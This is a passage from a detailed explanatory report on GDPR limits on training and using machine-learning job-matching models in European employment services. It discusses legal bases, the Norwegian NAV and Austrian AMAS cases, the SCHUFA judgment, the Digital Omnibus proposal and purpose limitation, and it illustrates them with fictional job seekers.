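# GDPR limits on using job-seeker data in machine-learning job matching: purpose limitation, data minimisation, sharing and encryption

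## How job matching uses personal data, and the rules that apply

Public employment services and private agencies in the European Union increasingly use machine learning to help match job seekers with employers. The software finds patterns in the records of past job seekers and uses those patterns to rank vacancies, courses or forms of support for new job seekers. The records are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, limits the purposes for which a service may use them, how much of them it may use and who may receive them. It also requires the service to keep them secure.

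### What an employment service does and what it records

A public employment service registers people who are out of work, assesses what help they need, agrees a plan with them, refers them to vacancies and training, and advises employers. Some services also pay unemployment benefit. Only 38% of the countries in a recent world survey offer the full range of services, with both income support and labour market programmes, according to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), a statement from WAPES, the services' world association. Private agencies do a narrower job, mostly recruitment. Europe's public registers in 2024 included 10.3 million people who had been registered as unemployed for a year or more, about half of everyone registered, according to *Trends in PES*, a survey of Europe's public services by Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026).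 These figures exclude Romania and Norway.

The job-seeker record is everything the service holds on one person. At registration, job seekers provide their identity, work history, skills, and wishes such as the lowest wage or longest commute they would accept. Advisers add notes and outcomes. The service's website records clicks and applications, which most people do not think of as information they have provided. Other authorities may also contribute data. The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* describes how the Greek service exchanges employment, tax and social security data with them through a central government hub.

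Services feed these records to several types of AI tool. Some recommend vacancies, and others recommend training, including one at France Travail, the French public employment service. Other tools extract skills from CVs and job advertisements, estimate a person's chances of finding work, or answer questions as chatbots. A few need little or no data from the job seeker. France's La Bonne Boîte, for example, uses the declarations employers file before each hire to predict which firms will soon recruit. Private recruiters use more personal data, and *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching* (Broecke, 2023) describes tools that analyse a candidate's face and voice during an interview.

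Estimates of how many public employment services use AI vary widely. WAPES puts the share using tools such as chatbots at 4% worldwide, while Jalvingh and colleagues found that 19 of 32 European services (59%) use AI of some kind. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a news summary of the European survey, gives 63% for profiling or matching alone. That share cannot be higher than the share for all uses combined, so the count in the full report by Jalvingh and colleagues is safer to use. An earlier OECD paper, *A new dawn for public employment services*, put the share among its member countries at half and named matching as the most common use.

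### From record to ranked list

In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) built and tested several matching systems with France Travail.

The researchers first linked administrative files on job seekers and vacancies in the former region of Rhône-Alpes to behaviour on the service's website, which gave them over 1.1 million search sessions, 516,776 vacancies and 75,744 hires. Caseworkers record hires but can miss those made outside the service, so the researchers added employers' pre-hire declarations, a second government dataset.

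The next step turns the records into numbers. Simple fields, such as years of experience or a driving licence (recorded as one or zero), become features. Text needs an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. *CareerBERT* (2025), a research system, places CVs and occupations from ESCO, the EU's classification of jobs and skills, in a shared embedding space and recommends 20 occupations for each CV. The job board CareerBuilder also uses embeddings to match candidates with jobs. It clusters and compresses them so that it can search them while the user waits, according to *Embedding-based Recommender System for Job to Candidate Matching on Scale* (2021). In the French system, one neural network converts each job seeker's features into a list of 872 numbers, and another does the same for each vacancy.

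Training then fits the model to what happened to earlier job seekers. For each person who found work, the vacancy that led to the hire serves as the right answer and a random sample of other vacancies as wrong ones. The model gives every pair of person and vacancy a score, and training penalises it whenever the right answer fails to beat a wrong one by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, margin − (score of the hired vacancy − score of the other vacancy))

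The software adjusts the networks to reduce the sum of these penalties. Hires are only one possible target. Bied and colleagues list a Swedish system that learns from clicks and a CareerBuilder system that learns from applications. The target matters for data protection because training on clicks requires a log of what people looked at, while training on hires requires records of which jobs they got.

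Using the model is a separate operation from training it. The trained model takes the record of one current job seeker, scores the open vacancies and sorts them by score, and the website shows the top of the list.

A service can also rank vacancies without learning from anyone's history. France Travail's existing approach compares what a person asks for and can do with what a vacancy offers and requires, and adds up the results using fixed weights. In the version that Bied and colleagues rebuilt for their tests, occupation and skills each have a weight of 0.332, geographic mobility 0.1 and desired wage 0.066. Unlike the machine-learning system, it does not use age, sex or number of children. On average, the trained model's top vacancy comes 2,027th in the ranking by search criteria. The trained model's recommendations had a median estimated chance of success of 6%, against 2% for the other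 list, but the estimate is derived from the trained model's score and so is biased in that model's favour.

The last step is to record how job seekers respond. The team emailed 102,314 job seekers in a first experiment and 150,000 in a second; 18,947 and 30,973 of them, respectively, clicked a consent link, opened their list and entered the study. The researchers tracked clicks, applications and hires, and for the second experiment they built new models that also used application behaviour. The new models attracted clearly more clicks and applications than the two original systems, which is evidence that behavioural data improve a matching model. However, participants gave their consent at the point of use, while the team had trained its first model on the records of people who used the service earlier.

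### Matching, risk profiling and benefit checks

Employment services run two other kinds of analysis on the same records, and it is easy to confuse them with matching.

Risk profiling estimates how likely a person is to stay unemployed. It produces a judgement about the person rather than a list of jobs, and that judgement usually determines how much help they get and how soon. The Flemish service, VDAB, uses more than 400 characteristics to predict whether someone will find work within six months. It puts those with a chance below 35% in a red group, which counsellors contact first. The Dutch service started with 550 candidate items and cut them to 20, nearly all from an online questionnaire. An OECD survey in spring 2023 found that 78% of services had a profiling tool, and roughly one in six used AI for it. Austria's service piloted a statistical model of this kind, and Norway's developed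 one to predict the length of sick leave.

A benefit check establishes whether a claimant meets the conditions for payment, for instance whether declared earnings agree with tax records. An adverse result can stop someone's income, whereas a poor job match only wastes their time. A work history supplied to find a job can also be used to check a benefit claim, but the GDPR requires this new purpose to be assessed separately from the original one.

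Employment services use the word "profiling" only for the risk estimate. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines it more broadly, as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health or interests. A matching score is therefore also profiling under the GDPR.

### The GDPR's vocabulary and principles

The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018 and also binds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it through a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of December 2026, negotiations continue and the existing text still applies.

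Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A client number counts, even without a name, if somebody can trace it to its owner. Dates of birth and advisers' opinions of job seekers count too. Processing means almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, combining, consulting, sending and deleting them. Training a model on job-seeker records is processing, and so is applying the model to one person.

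The controller decides why and how to process the data. An employment service that commissions a matching model is normally the controller, and a cloud company that stores the records on its instructions is a processor. If the cloud company starts using the records to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use and is responsible for it.

Every processing operation needs a legal basis, and Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or another party. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. A public employment service will therefore usually rely on its public task, which must have a basis in law, while a private agency has more options.

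Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data unless one of its exceptions applies. A controller relying on an exception also needs a legal basis. The special categories are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation.

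Article 5 then sets principles that hold whatever the legal basis:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller must have a legal basis, treat people fairly and tell them what it does.
- Purpose limitation: data collected for stated purposes may not be further used in a way incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
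- Accuracy: the controller must correct or erase wrong data.
- Storage limitation: data may identify people only for as long as the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality, or security in plainer terms: the controller must protect data against unauthorised access, loss and damage with measures that suit the risk.
- Accountability: the controller must be able to show that it complies with all of these.

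None of the principles mentions machine learning. How they apply to a model depends on which fields it uses, whose records it was trained on and what the service does with the score.

### An invented service and one score

A small example makes those details easier to follow. Suppose the public employment service in Veldania, an imaginary EU member state, keeps a record with twelve fields for each job-seeker. One record belongs to Irma Holt, a fictional job-seeker who used to be a warehouse supervisor.

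| Field | Irma Holt's entry | Bearing on matching |
|---|---|---|
| Client number | 480217 | None; it ties the other fields together |
| Name and address | Irma Holt, 14 Mill Lane, Orrin | Location only, for travel time |
| Date of birth | 3 May 1974 | Doubtful |
| Sex | Female | Doubtful, though useful for detecting discrimination |
| Country of birth | Morocco | Doubtful; can point to ethnic origin |
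| Work history | 11 years in a warehouse, 4 of them as shift supervisor | Direct |
| Skills and qualifications | Forklift licence, stock-control software | Direct |
| Job wishes | Day shifts, 30 hours a week, at most 40 minutes' travel | Direct |
| Benefits | Unemployment benefit since February 2026 | None |
| Health limitations | No lifting above 10 kg | Direct for some jobs; special category |
| Activity log | 63 clicks, 9 applications, no hire yet | Shows interests; supplies outcomes for training |
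| Adviser's note | "Back still painful. Wants Fridays free for prayers." | Mixed; reveals health and religion |

The health field is both useful and sensitive, so sorting the fields into good and bad will not determine what the model may read. The adviser's note is a different problem because nobody designed it to hold religious data, but a program that reads free text will process whatever the adviser typed.

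Veldania's matching model turns each record and each vacancy into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Its vectors have three positions, which one can think of as warehouse work, customer contact and supervision. Irma's vector is (3, 1, 2), and the vector for a stock controller's job at a depot is (2, 0, 1). The score is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results.

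(3, 1, 2) · (2, 0, 1) = 3×2 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 8

A sales job with the vector (0, 3, 1) scores 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, so the depot job appears above it on Irma's list. The French model is far larger and splits each vector into three blocks: geography, skills and everything else. A table of learned weights links each of the job seeker's blocks to the vacancy's block of the same kind. Any position in the job seeker's skills block can therefore interact with any position in the vacancy's skills block, but not with geography. The score is the sum of the three results. The positions within a block have no names, because training sets the numbers and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for.

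Suppose Irma takes the sales job. The service logs the hire and uses her record in the next round of training. The sales job, which scored 5, is now the right answer, and the job that scored 8 is a wrong one. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 1 − (5 − 8) = 4. The software changes the model's weights to reduce this penalty, and the service then uses the new weights to score everyone else on its register.

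## Whether the law lets an employment service train a model on its records

When Veldania's employment service uses Irma Holt's hire in the next round of training, her record affects the rankings that other people see. The GDPR sets two separate conditions for this. The service needs a legal basis under Article 6. Training must also either be one of the purposes for which the service collected the record or pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4). A service could announce in its privacy notice that it trains models and still lack a legal basis, or it could have a legal basis but train on records that it collected for an incompatible purpose.

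Training a model and using it are also separate processing operations, so the service needs a legal basis for each. Norway's regulator was fairly comfortable with using a model but doubted that the law allowed training it.

### The legal bases available

A controller must identify its legal basis before it starts processing, and none of the six legal bases ranks above the others, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests. The Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. Most of the six bases are of little help for training a matching model.

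| Legal basis in Article 6(1) | Public employment service | Private agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Consent | Rarely free | Possible if refusal costs the person nothing |
| (b) Contract | Seldom fits, since registration is not normally a contract | Covers finding work for the client; hard to stretch to training for other clients' benefit |
| (c) Legal obligation | Only if a law orders the processing | Same |
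| (d) Vital interests | No | No |
| (e) Public task | The usual basis | Only if the law gives the agency such a task |
| (f) Legitimate interests | Not for its tasks | The usual candidate |

Article 6(1)(e) covers processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority. Under Article 6(3), EU or national law, not the public service itself, must lay down the basis for that processing, and the law must pursue an aim in the public interest and be proportionate to it.

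The GDPR is less clear about how much detail the law must contain. Its recitals, the explanatory preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, suggest different answers. Under Recital 41, the law should be clear and precise, and people should be able to foresee how it will be applied. Under Recital 45, one law can cover several processing operations. A statute that tells a service to bring job seekers and employers together plainly supports keeping a register of both, but much less obviously supports training a model on the records of people who found work years ago.

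Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely. Recital 43 warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, in particular where the controller is a public authority. An employment office can send claimants on a course, refer them to a job and, in some countries, stop their benefit. Many claimants would therefore agree rather than risk refusing, even if the form promises that refusal has no consequences.

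Consent also has practical drawbacks for training. People can withdraw it at any time, and those who give it may differ from those who do not. In the first French experiment by Bied and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of the job seekers who were emailed consented and entered the study. Most of the others probably just ignored the email, but a model trained only on people who agreed would have no data from them. Consent works better for an optional extra, such as trying an experimental list of vacancies, because anyone who declines keeps the normal service.

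Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their tasks because the legislature has to provide the legal basis for their use of personal data (recital 47). The EDPB's 2024 draft guidelines allowed rare exceptions, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Training a matching model is unlikely to be one of them, because matching people with jobs is a public employment service's core task.

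A private agency can rely on legitimate interests if it meets three conditions, which it must assess and document beforehand. Suppose Irma also registers with a private agency that wants to train a ranking model on its past placements.

- The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than speculative. Better matching should qualify.
- The processing must be necessary. If the agency could achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means, for example without reading advisers' notes, it has to use those means.
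- Irma's interests, rights and freedoms must not override the agency's interest. The EDPB lists the impact on the person, their reasonable expectations and any extra safeguards among the factors to weigh.

Irma would probably expect an agency to learn from its successful placements, but she would be more surprised to find that it had analysed a remark about her prayers. Even if she expected it, the agency would need an Article 9 exception to use that remark or the information about her back problem, and Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. European regulators have accepted that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that relying on that basis is often difficult in practice.

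### Norway: a basis for use, doubt about training

Norway's labour and welfare administration, NAV, wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away from work. Norwegian law requires a meeting between NAV, the employee, the employer and whoever certified the sick leave by week 26, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to call the meeting, and it suspected it was calling too many. Its model would estimate the length of the absence and show the adviser three factors suggesting a longer absence and three suggesting a shorter one. The adviser would then decide whether to call the meeting.

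NAV brought the almost finished tool to the regulatory sandbox of Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, where the regulator works through legal questions with organisations. The project's final report, NAV (2022), treats the legal basis for developing the model separately from the legal basis for using it.

To use the model, NAV relied on its public task and, because the model processed health data, on the Article 9 exception for social security law. The supporting national provisions covered following up people on sick leave, gathering the information NAV needs and investigating a case properly before deciding it. NAV argued that no statute had to mention a prediction model, provided that using one was necessary and proportionate. Datatilsynet agreed that NAV could have a legal basis for using the model.

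Datatilsynet doubted, however, that NAV had a legal basis for training the model. Training required large numbers of records on people who were no longer on sick leave, including their diagnoses, earlier absences and free text from sick notes. None of this would help decide those people's own cases. The provisions NAV cited allow it to process data to decide whether a particular person needs a meeting, and on a natural reading they do not cover building a tool from other people's records. Datatilsynet also held that the more intrusive the processing is, the clearer the law should be.

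That doubt affected the whole project because, under the detailed assessment, use is lawful only if development was lawful. The short conclusions leave out this condition. Datatilsynet's *NAV*, the English summary, states that NAV has a legal basis for using AI as support and that the position on development is uncertain. Someone who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that NAV was free to use the model it had already built.

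Datatilsynet proposed legislation as the remedy. It observed that the laws governing how public bodies process personal data seldom allow for machine learning, and that NAV would need a clear and explicit legal basis to develop the model further. A legislative process, with consultation and published studies, would also give the public a say in whether the state should build such tools. The sandbox's conclusions are non-binding guidance, and NAV remained responsible for its own legal assessment, but the reasoning applies easily to job matching. On this reading, a statute that lets Veldania's service use Irma's record to find her a job does not let it use that record to find jobs for other people.

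### Austria: the AMAS case

Austria's courts have examined the same legal basis in a case about scoring current job seekers. The country's public employment service, the AMS, began in 2016 to develop a statistical model called AMAS (Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, or labour market chances assistance system). Advisers were to use it for every client from 1 January 2021. It estimated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period, and the judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, lists its ten inputs:

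- age group
- sex
- nationality, by group of countries
- education
- health impairment
- care duties
- occupational group
- previous career
- the regional labour market
- how long the person's case with the service had lasted

AMAS then put each person in one of three groups, according to whether their chances of finding work were high, medium or low. Advisers were to discuss the result with the person, decide the group themselves and agree a plan for support. If the person disagreed about their chances, the adviser had to record this in the plan. The model did not include motivation, debts, addiction or housing, which an adviser might well consider important.

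On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing from 1 January 2021 unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued mainly that the employment service's statute set out general aims and tasks but did not authorise this processing. It argued that profiling produces additional information about a person (an "informationeller Mehrwert"), and that the statute must refer to that expressly. It also considered that AMAS fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions taken solely by automated means. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority thought that such guidelines offered no binding protection and that advisers with little time for each client might adopt the score.

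The service appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court set the ban aside. The court rejected the argument about additional information because any assessment of someone's chances involves weighting the facts, whether an adviser or a program does it, and Articles 6 and 9 do not distinguish between automated and manual processing. It found that the statute authorised the service to use these data. It also found that Article 22 did not apply, because advisers took the final decision under binding guidelines, and it treated whether they actually followed those guidelines as a separate issue.

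This reply does not fully answer the regulator's argument. The AMAS estimate is new information in the ordinary sense, because it depends on what happened to many other people with similar characteristics, and an adviser cannot find it by reading one client's file. However, that does not mean the statute has to mention it, and the regulator also lost on that question in the higher court.

### What the Supreme Administrative Court decided

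On 21 December 2023, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's judgment. The regulator therefore formally won, but the court agreed with the employment service on the legal basis.

The court first held that a stricter Austrian rule, which requires specific statutory authorisation when a state authority interferes with data protection, did not apply. Deciding on unemployment benefit is an exercise of official power, but advising people and drawing up support plans is a service open to anyone, including people who receive no benefit. No benefit sanction follows directly from the plan. The court therefore tested AMAS against the GDPR alone.

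It held that Article 6(1)(e) requires the law to describe the public task clearly and the processing to serve that task, but does not require the law to describe the processing itself. The employment service's statute sets out the service's task, its aims and the principles it must follow, lists the data it may process, and allows processing only where it is essential for the task. Job seekers can foresee that the service will use their data to estimate their chances, because such estimates are obviously relevant to placing them efficiently.

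The court reached the same result for health data. Article 9(2)(g) permits processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and getting people into work meets that standard. The court gave weight to the fact that the service processed only data on health conditions that limit the work a person can do, and that the statute forbids it to disclose health data to employers. The court accepted that profiling might be a special form of processing, but found nothing in Articles 6 and 9 that requires a more detailed law for it. Article 22 addresses the special risks of profiling.

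This is hard to reconcile with the view from Norway, where Datatilsynet wanted a clearer law for more intrusive processing. The Austrian court was satisfied with a clearly defined task. They differ partly because NAV relied on provisions about a single step in an individual case, while the Austrian statute combines a broad task with a list of data. The stage of processing also differs. The Austrian ban concerned estimating current job seekers' chances, and the court did not separately examine training on former clients' records. It did mention the service's statutory duty to monitor the labour market and keep statistics, which would be a natural starting point for arguing that training is lawful. A supreme court ruling also carries more weight than sandbox guidance, although only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question for every member state.

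### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The Austrian service lost in 2023 because of Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice has held that a national law authorising such decisions must provide the same protections.

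On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final step. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sent the scores to banks, which decided whether to lend. According to the referring court, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the bank's action depended decisively on it.

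The Court's main reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually could not because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The Austrian court had waited for this judgment and applied it two weeks later. It held that AMAS was profiling, and that the score was itself an automated decision if it was decisive in assigning a person to a group and this significantly affected them, even though an adviser formally chose the group. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely solely on the score, but they did not rule out that it was decisive.

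SCHUFA involved two separate companies, whereas the Austrian service both calculated the score and acted on it. This difference could be an objection to applying SCHUFA, because the gap in legal protection that worried the Court of Justice is smaller when one organisation holds all the information. But the Verwaltungsgerichtshof was more concerned that a purely formal separation between the score and the decision would defeat the protection, which can also happen inside one organisation.

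The court could not decide whether AMAS was decisive, because the lower court had not established how advisers would use the score, which other factors they would consider or how much those factors would count. It found no provision in the employment service's statute authorising an automated decision of this kind. It left open whether another legal rule might do so, since the GDPR does not require an act of parliament. It sent the case back to the Federal Administrative Court for a hearing.

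On 1 September 2025 that court ruled for the employment service. Under the 2023 judgment, it could do so only if the score was not decisive or if a sufficiently clear legal rule outside the statute permitted the automated decision. The earlier findings on Articles 6 and 9 already favoured the service.

The same test would apply to a tool in Veldania that sorts people into groups, but the courts have not put a figure on "decisive". In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 clients, advisers might choose the same group as the model in 700 cases when they cannot see its suggestion and in 960 when they can. The 960 alone would be weak evidence that the score influences decisions, because advisers can independently choose the same group as the model. The increase of 260 would be better evidence. In the Norwegian sandbox, Datatilsynet likewise called for routines to detect whether decisions were becoming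 fully automated in practice, and warned that advisers with a heavy workload might accept every prediction without assessing it.

Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how the decision affects the person. According to NAV's sandbox report, a fully automated decision to call someone to a meeting might fall under the article, because the person must attend and could in the worst case lose their sickness benefit. Someone who is not called can still ask for a meeting, and as long as that option is real, the decision not to call them probably falls outside the article. The report also treated the prediction itself as harmless, on the grounds that only the decision about the meeting could affect anyone. That is no longer a safe assumption after the SCHUFA judgment, which came nearly two years later.

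An ordinary list of recommended vacancies is less likely to fall under the prohibition than AMAS or the Norwegian model. Irma's list ranks the depot job above the sales job, but she can ignore the order and apply for whatever she likes. Her position would change if the service sent employers only the highest-scoring candidates, or if she had to apply for the top vacancy or lose her benefits. The same score from the same model could then determine whether she gets an interview or keeps her income.

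### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, the proposed reform of the GDPR, would add an article on AI, which the European Commission numbered 88c. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, calls it Article 88bis in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and in early October its political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament, Council and Commission then have to agree on a common text.

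The Council's version would let a controller process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, writes that many AI developers already rely on this basis and that its use has been legally contested. The new article would confirm that it is available. Cornelißen adds that controllers would still have to balance the interests involved, and that the Council wants safeguards and the right to object to apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

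Supporters want legal certainty and lower costs. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Ireland, which held the Council presidency, argued that the package as a whole would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. The case for the AI article is strongest for smaller firms, which may struggle to judge whether a regulator will accept their reasoning.

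The privacy organisation noyb regards the same text as a general licence. It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' commercial interests would automatically prevail over people's rights, even for decades-old data and for people who had never been the company's customers. It also argues that the Council's safeguards add nothing, because they refer to existing duties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objects to linking the large-scale development of models to legitimate interests. The EU's data protection authorities see no need for the new provision, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, which summarise their joint opinion of February 2026.

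Some of the people who would apply the rules also oppose the change. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations develop and operate AI with personal data without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. The question also overstates the change, since the GDPR already allows processing without consent on five other grounds.

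Whether noyb's fear is justified depends on how courts would treat the balancing test. If the new article only confirms that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, it settles the easiest of the three conditions. An agency would still have to show that it needs the records and that job seekers' interests do not prevail. If courts read the article as meaning that the legislature had already done the balancing, noyb's fear would be more justified. A reference to Article 6(1)(f) supports the narrower reading, but an explicit statement in the final text would be safer.

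The change would strengthen private employment agencies' argument for training on ordinary fields such as work history and skills. It would help much less with health data, because an agency that asks every client about health limitations collects the answers on purpose. As Cornelißen describes it, the Council's exception covers sensitive data that end up in training material incidentally, and a company that finds such data must delete them if it can.

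Public employment services would gain very little from the article because it relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis that public authorities cannot use for their tasks. Nothing in the reported Council position removes that restriction. Their clients already have a right to object, because Article 21 covers processing for a public task. Veldania's service would still need a basis in national or EU law for training a model. If its regulator took the Norwegian view, a general instruction to help people find work would not be enough.

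## Purpose limitation: when placement records may be reused

Even if Veldania's parliament gave its employment service a clear legal basis for training models, the service would still have to comply with purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires data to be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and allows further use only if it is compatible with them. This matters to employment services because a record that helps someone find work is also useful for training models, compiling statistics and checking whether people qualify for benefits.

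### Specified, explicit and compatible

A purpose is specified if the controller has identified it by the time it collects the data, in enough detail to tell which uses it covers. In a 2013 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. A purpose is explicit if the controller states it clearly enough for clients and regulators to understand it as the controller does. The GDPR does not define "compatible", but Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

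A very broad original purpose would make the compatibility test pointless, because almost any later use would fall inside it. Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, has come close to this. Its employment service, FOREM, keeps a single file on each job seeker, and regional law defines the file's purpose as tracking a person's integration into the labour market from the end of compulsory schooling until pension age. The Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, called this disproportionate in its *Avis n°132/2026 du 24 juin 2026* (2026) and repeated its advice to limit the purpose to the person's current search for work.

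Some scholars think machine learning has made purpose limitation unworkable. Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote several of them, including Moerel and Prins, who wrote in 2016 that the principle would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck disagree. They blame the difficulty of applying it on a lack of concrete guidance, weak enforcement and the cost of removing personal data from a trained model, rather than on the amount of data models need.

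### The five factors applied to ten years of placements

Suppose Veldania's service wants to train its matching model on 400,000 placement histories from 2016 to 2025. Each one contains a person's work history, skills and job wishes, the vacancies the service suggested and the job the person took. One belongs to Pavel Dorn, a fictional bus driver who found his job through the service in 2017 and has not used it since. His privacy notice said the service would use his information "to help you find suitable work and to pay your benefit". It did not mention training a model. The service can add training to its notice for new clients, but this does not change the purpose for which it collected Pavel's record.

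The service could avoid the compatibility test by getting consent from Pavel and everyone else, but this is hardly practical for people who left years ago. It could also avoid the test if the new purpose were authorised by an EU or national law that was necessary and proportionate to protect one of the public interests listed in Article 23(1). Otherwise, it has to consider the five factors. The list is not exhaustive, and the GDPR sets no weights or pass mark.

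**The link between the purposes.** The link is close because the service collected the histories to match people with jobs and will use the model to do the same. It would be even closer if the service trained the model only on the records of current clients, who would benefit from the result. Pavel already has a job, so he will benefit only if he loses it.

**The context of collection** includes the relationship between the person and the controller, and so what the person could reasonably expect. Pavel had little choice about giving his work history to a public authority that was paying his benefit. He would probably not be surprised that the service learns from its successful placements. He might be more surprised that it still uses a record from 2017, and most people would not expect it to analyse their clicks.

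**The nature of the data.** Work history and skills are fairly harmless, but health limitations and advisers' notes are not. The service can strengthen its case for reuse by leaving the limitations and notes out of the training data, and it would need an Article 9 exception to include health data anyway.

**The possible consequences.** Training the model has almost no direct effect on Pavel, apart from the risk that somebody steals the training copy. But the model affects current job seekers, who may see fewer suitable vacancies if it has learned a poor pattern. The consequences would be far more serious if the service later used the same model to decide who gets a place on a training course or whose benefits to check.

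Article 6(4)(e) names encryption and pseudonymisation as examples of safeguards. The service could replace client numbers with random codes, keep the table that links codes to people in a separate system, and encrypt the stored copy. These measures reduce the harm from a leak or a curious employee. They do not bring the new purpose any closer to the old one, since a service can train a model for almost any purpose on pseudonymised and encrypted records.

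Training a vacancy-ranking model on work histories, skills and outcomes probably passes the purpose-compatibility test if the service removes the sensitive fields and bars other uses of the model. The case for including a decade of clicks and free text is much weaker.

Passing the compatibility test may also make the legal basis easier to establish. Recital 50 states that a compatible further use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. But recitals are not binding, and relying on this one alone would be risky for a public service, given the doubts raised in Norway about a legal basis for training.

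### Digi: a copy is a further use

The Court of Justice applied the test to copied records in *Digi* (C-77/21), decided on 20 October 2022. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database. The company fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people and told the company, which then deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints.

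The Court held that recording and storing the data in the new database was further processing, even though the same company held both databases and the data had not changed. It then asked whether the copy's purpose had a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link to the original purpose, and whether the copy departed from what customers could legitimately expect. Digi had collected the data to conclude and carry out subscription contracts. Errors in the customer database could harm the service customers were paying for, so the Court saw a link between fixing errors and carrying out the contracts. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court.

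The Court held, however, that the storage limitation principle prohibits keeping such a copy for longer than the tests and corrections require, even if the copy was compatible with the original purpose when the company made it.

An employment service that copies 400,000 histories into a data scientist's workspace is therefore putting them to a further use, which it has to justify even if nobody outside the service ever sees them. The service should also decide beforehand when to delete the copy. That is harder to decide than it was for Digi, because a fault is fixed at some point, while a service may want to retrain its model every month.

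*Digi* gives only limited support for the training itself. The company copied existing customers' records to restore the service they already had, whereas Veldania's service would copy former clients' records to build something new for other people. The link between the original purpose and the new one may still be close enough, but the service would have to show this from the facts of its own case.

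### The argument that training only improves the service

Employment services and their suppliers are likely to defend training with a simpler argument, which avoids the five factors altogether:

1. The service collected the records in order to place job seekers in work.
2. Training on past placements makes the service better at placing job seekers.
3. Improving a service is part of providing it.
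4. Training therefore falls within the original purpose.

The first premise is ambiguous. Pavel gave his details so that the service could place him, but the purpose can also be described more broadly as placing job seekers, and then training a model looks like part of it. Datatilsynet read the Norwegian provisions narrowly, while the Austrian statute is easier to read broadly.

The second premise is a factual claim that the service should test. The French experiments give it some support, though they showed clear gains only in clicks and applications, not in hires. A service could not rely on this premise if its model did no better than a simple comparison of skills and wishes.

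The third premise is the weakest because, if any improvement counted as part of the original purpose, a controller could reuse data for nearly anything it does. An insurer could improve its service by studying its customers' medical files, and an employment service could argue that it improves support by finding out who is not really looking for work. *Digi* also counts against this premise, since the Court treated even the correction of errors as a separate purpose and then tested whether it was compatible with the original one.

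The argument therefore does not remove the need for the test. It is still useful when applying the test, because a measured improvement in placements is good evidence of a close link between model training and the original purpose.

### The exemption for research and statistics

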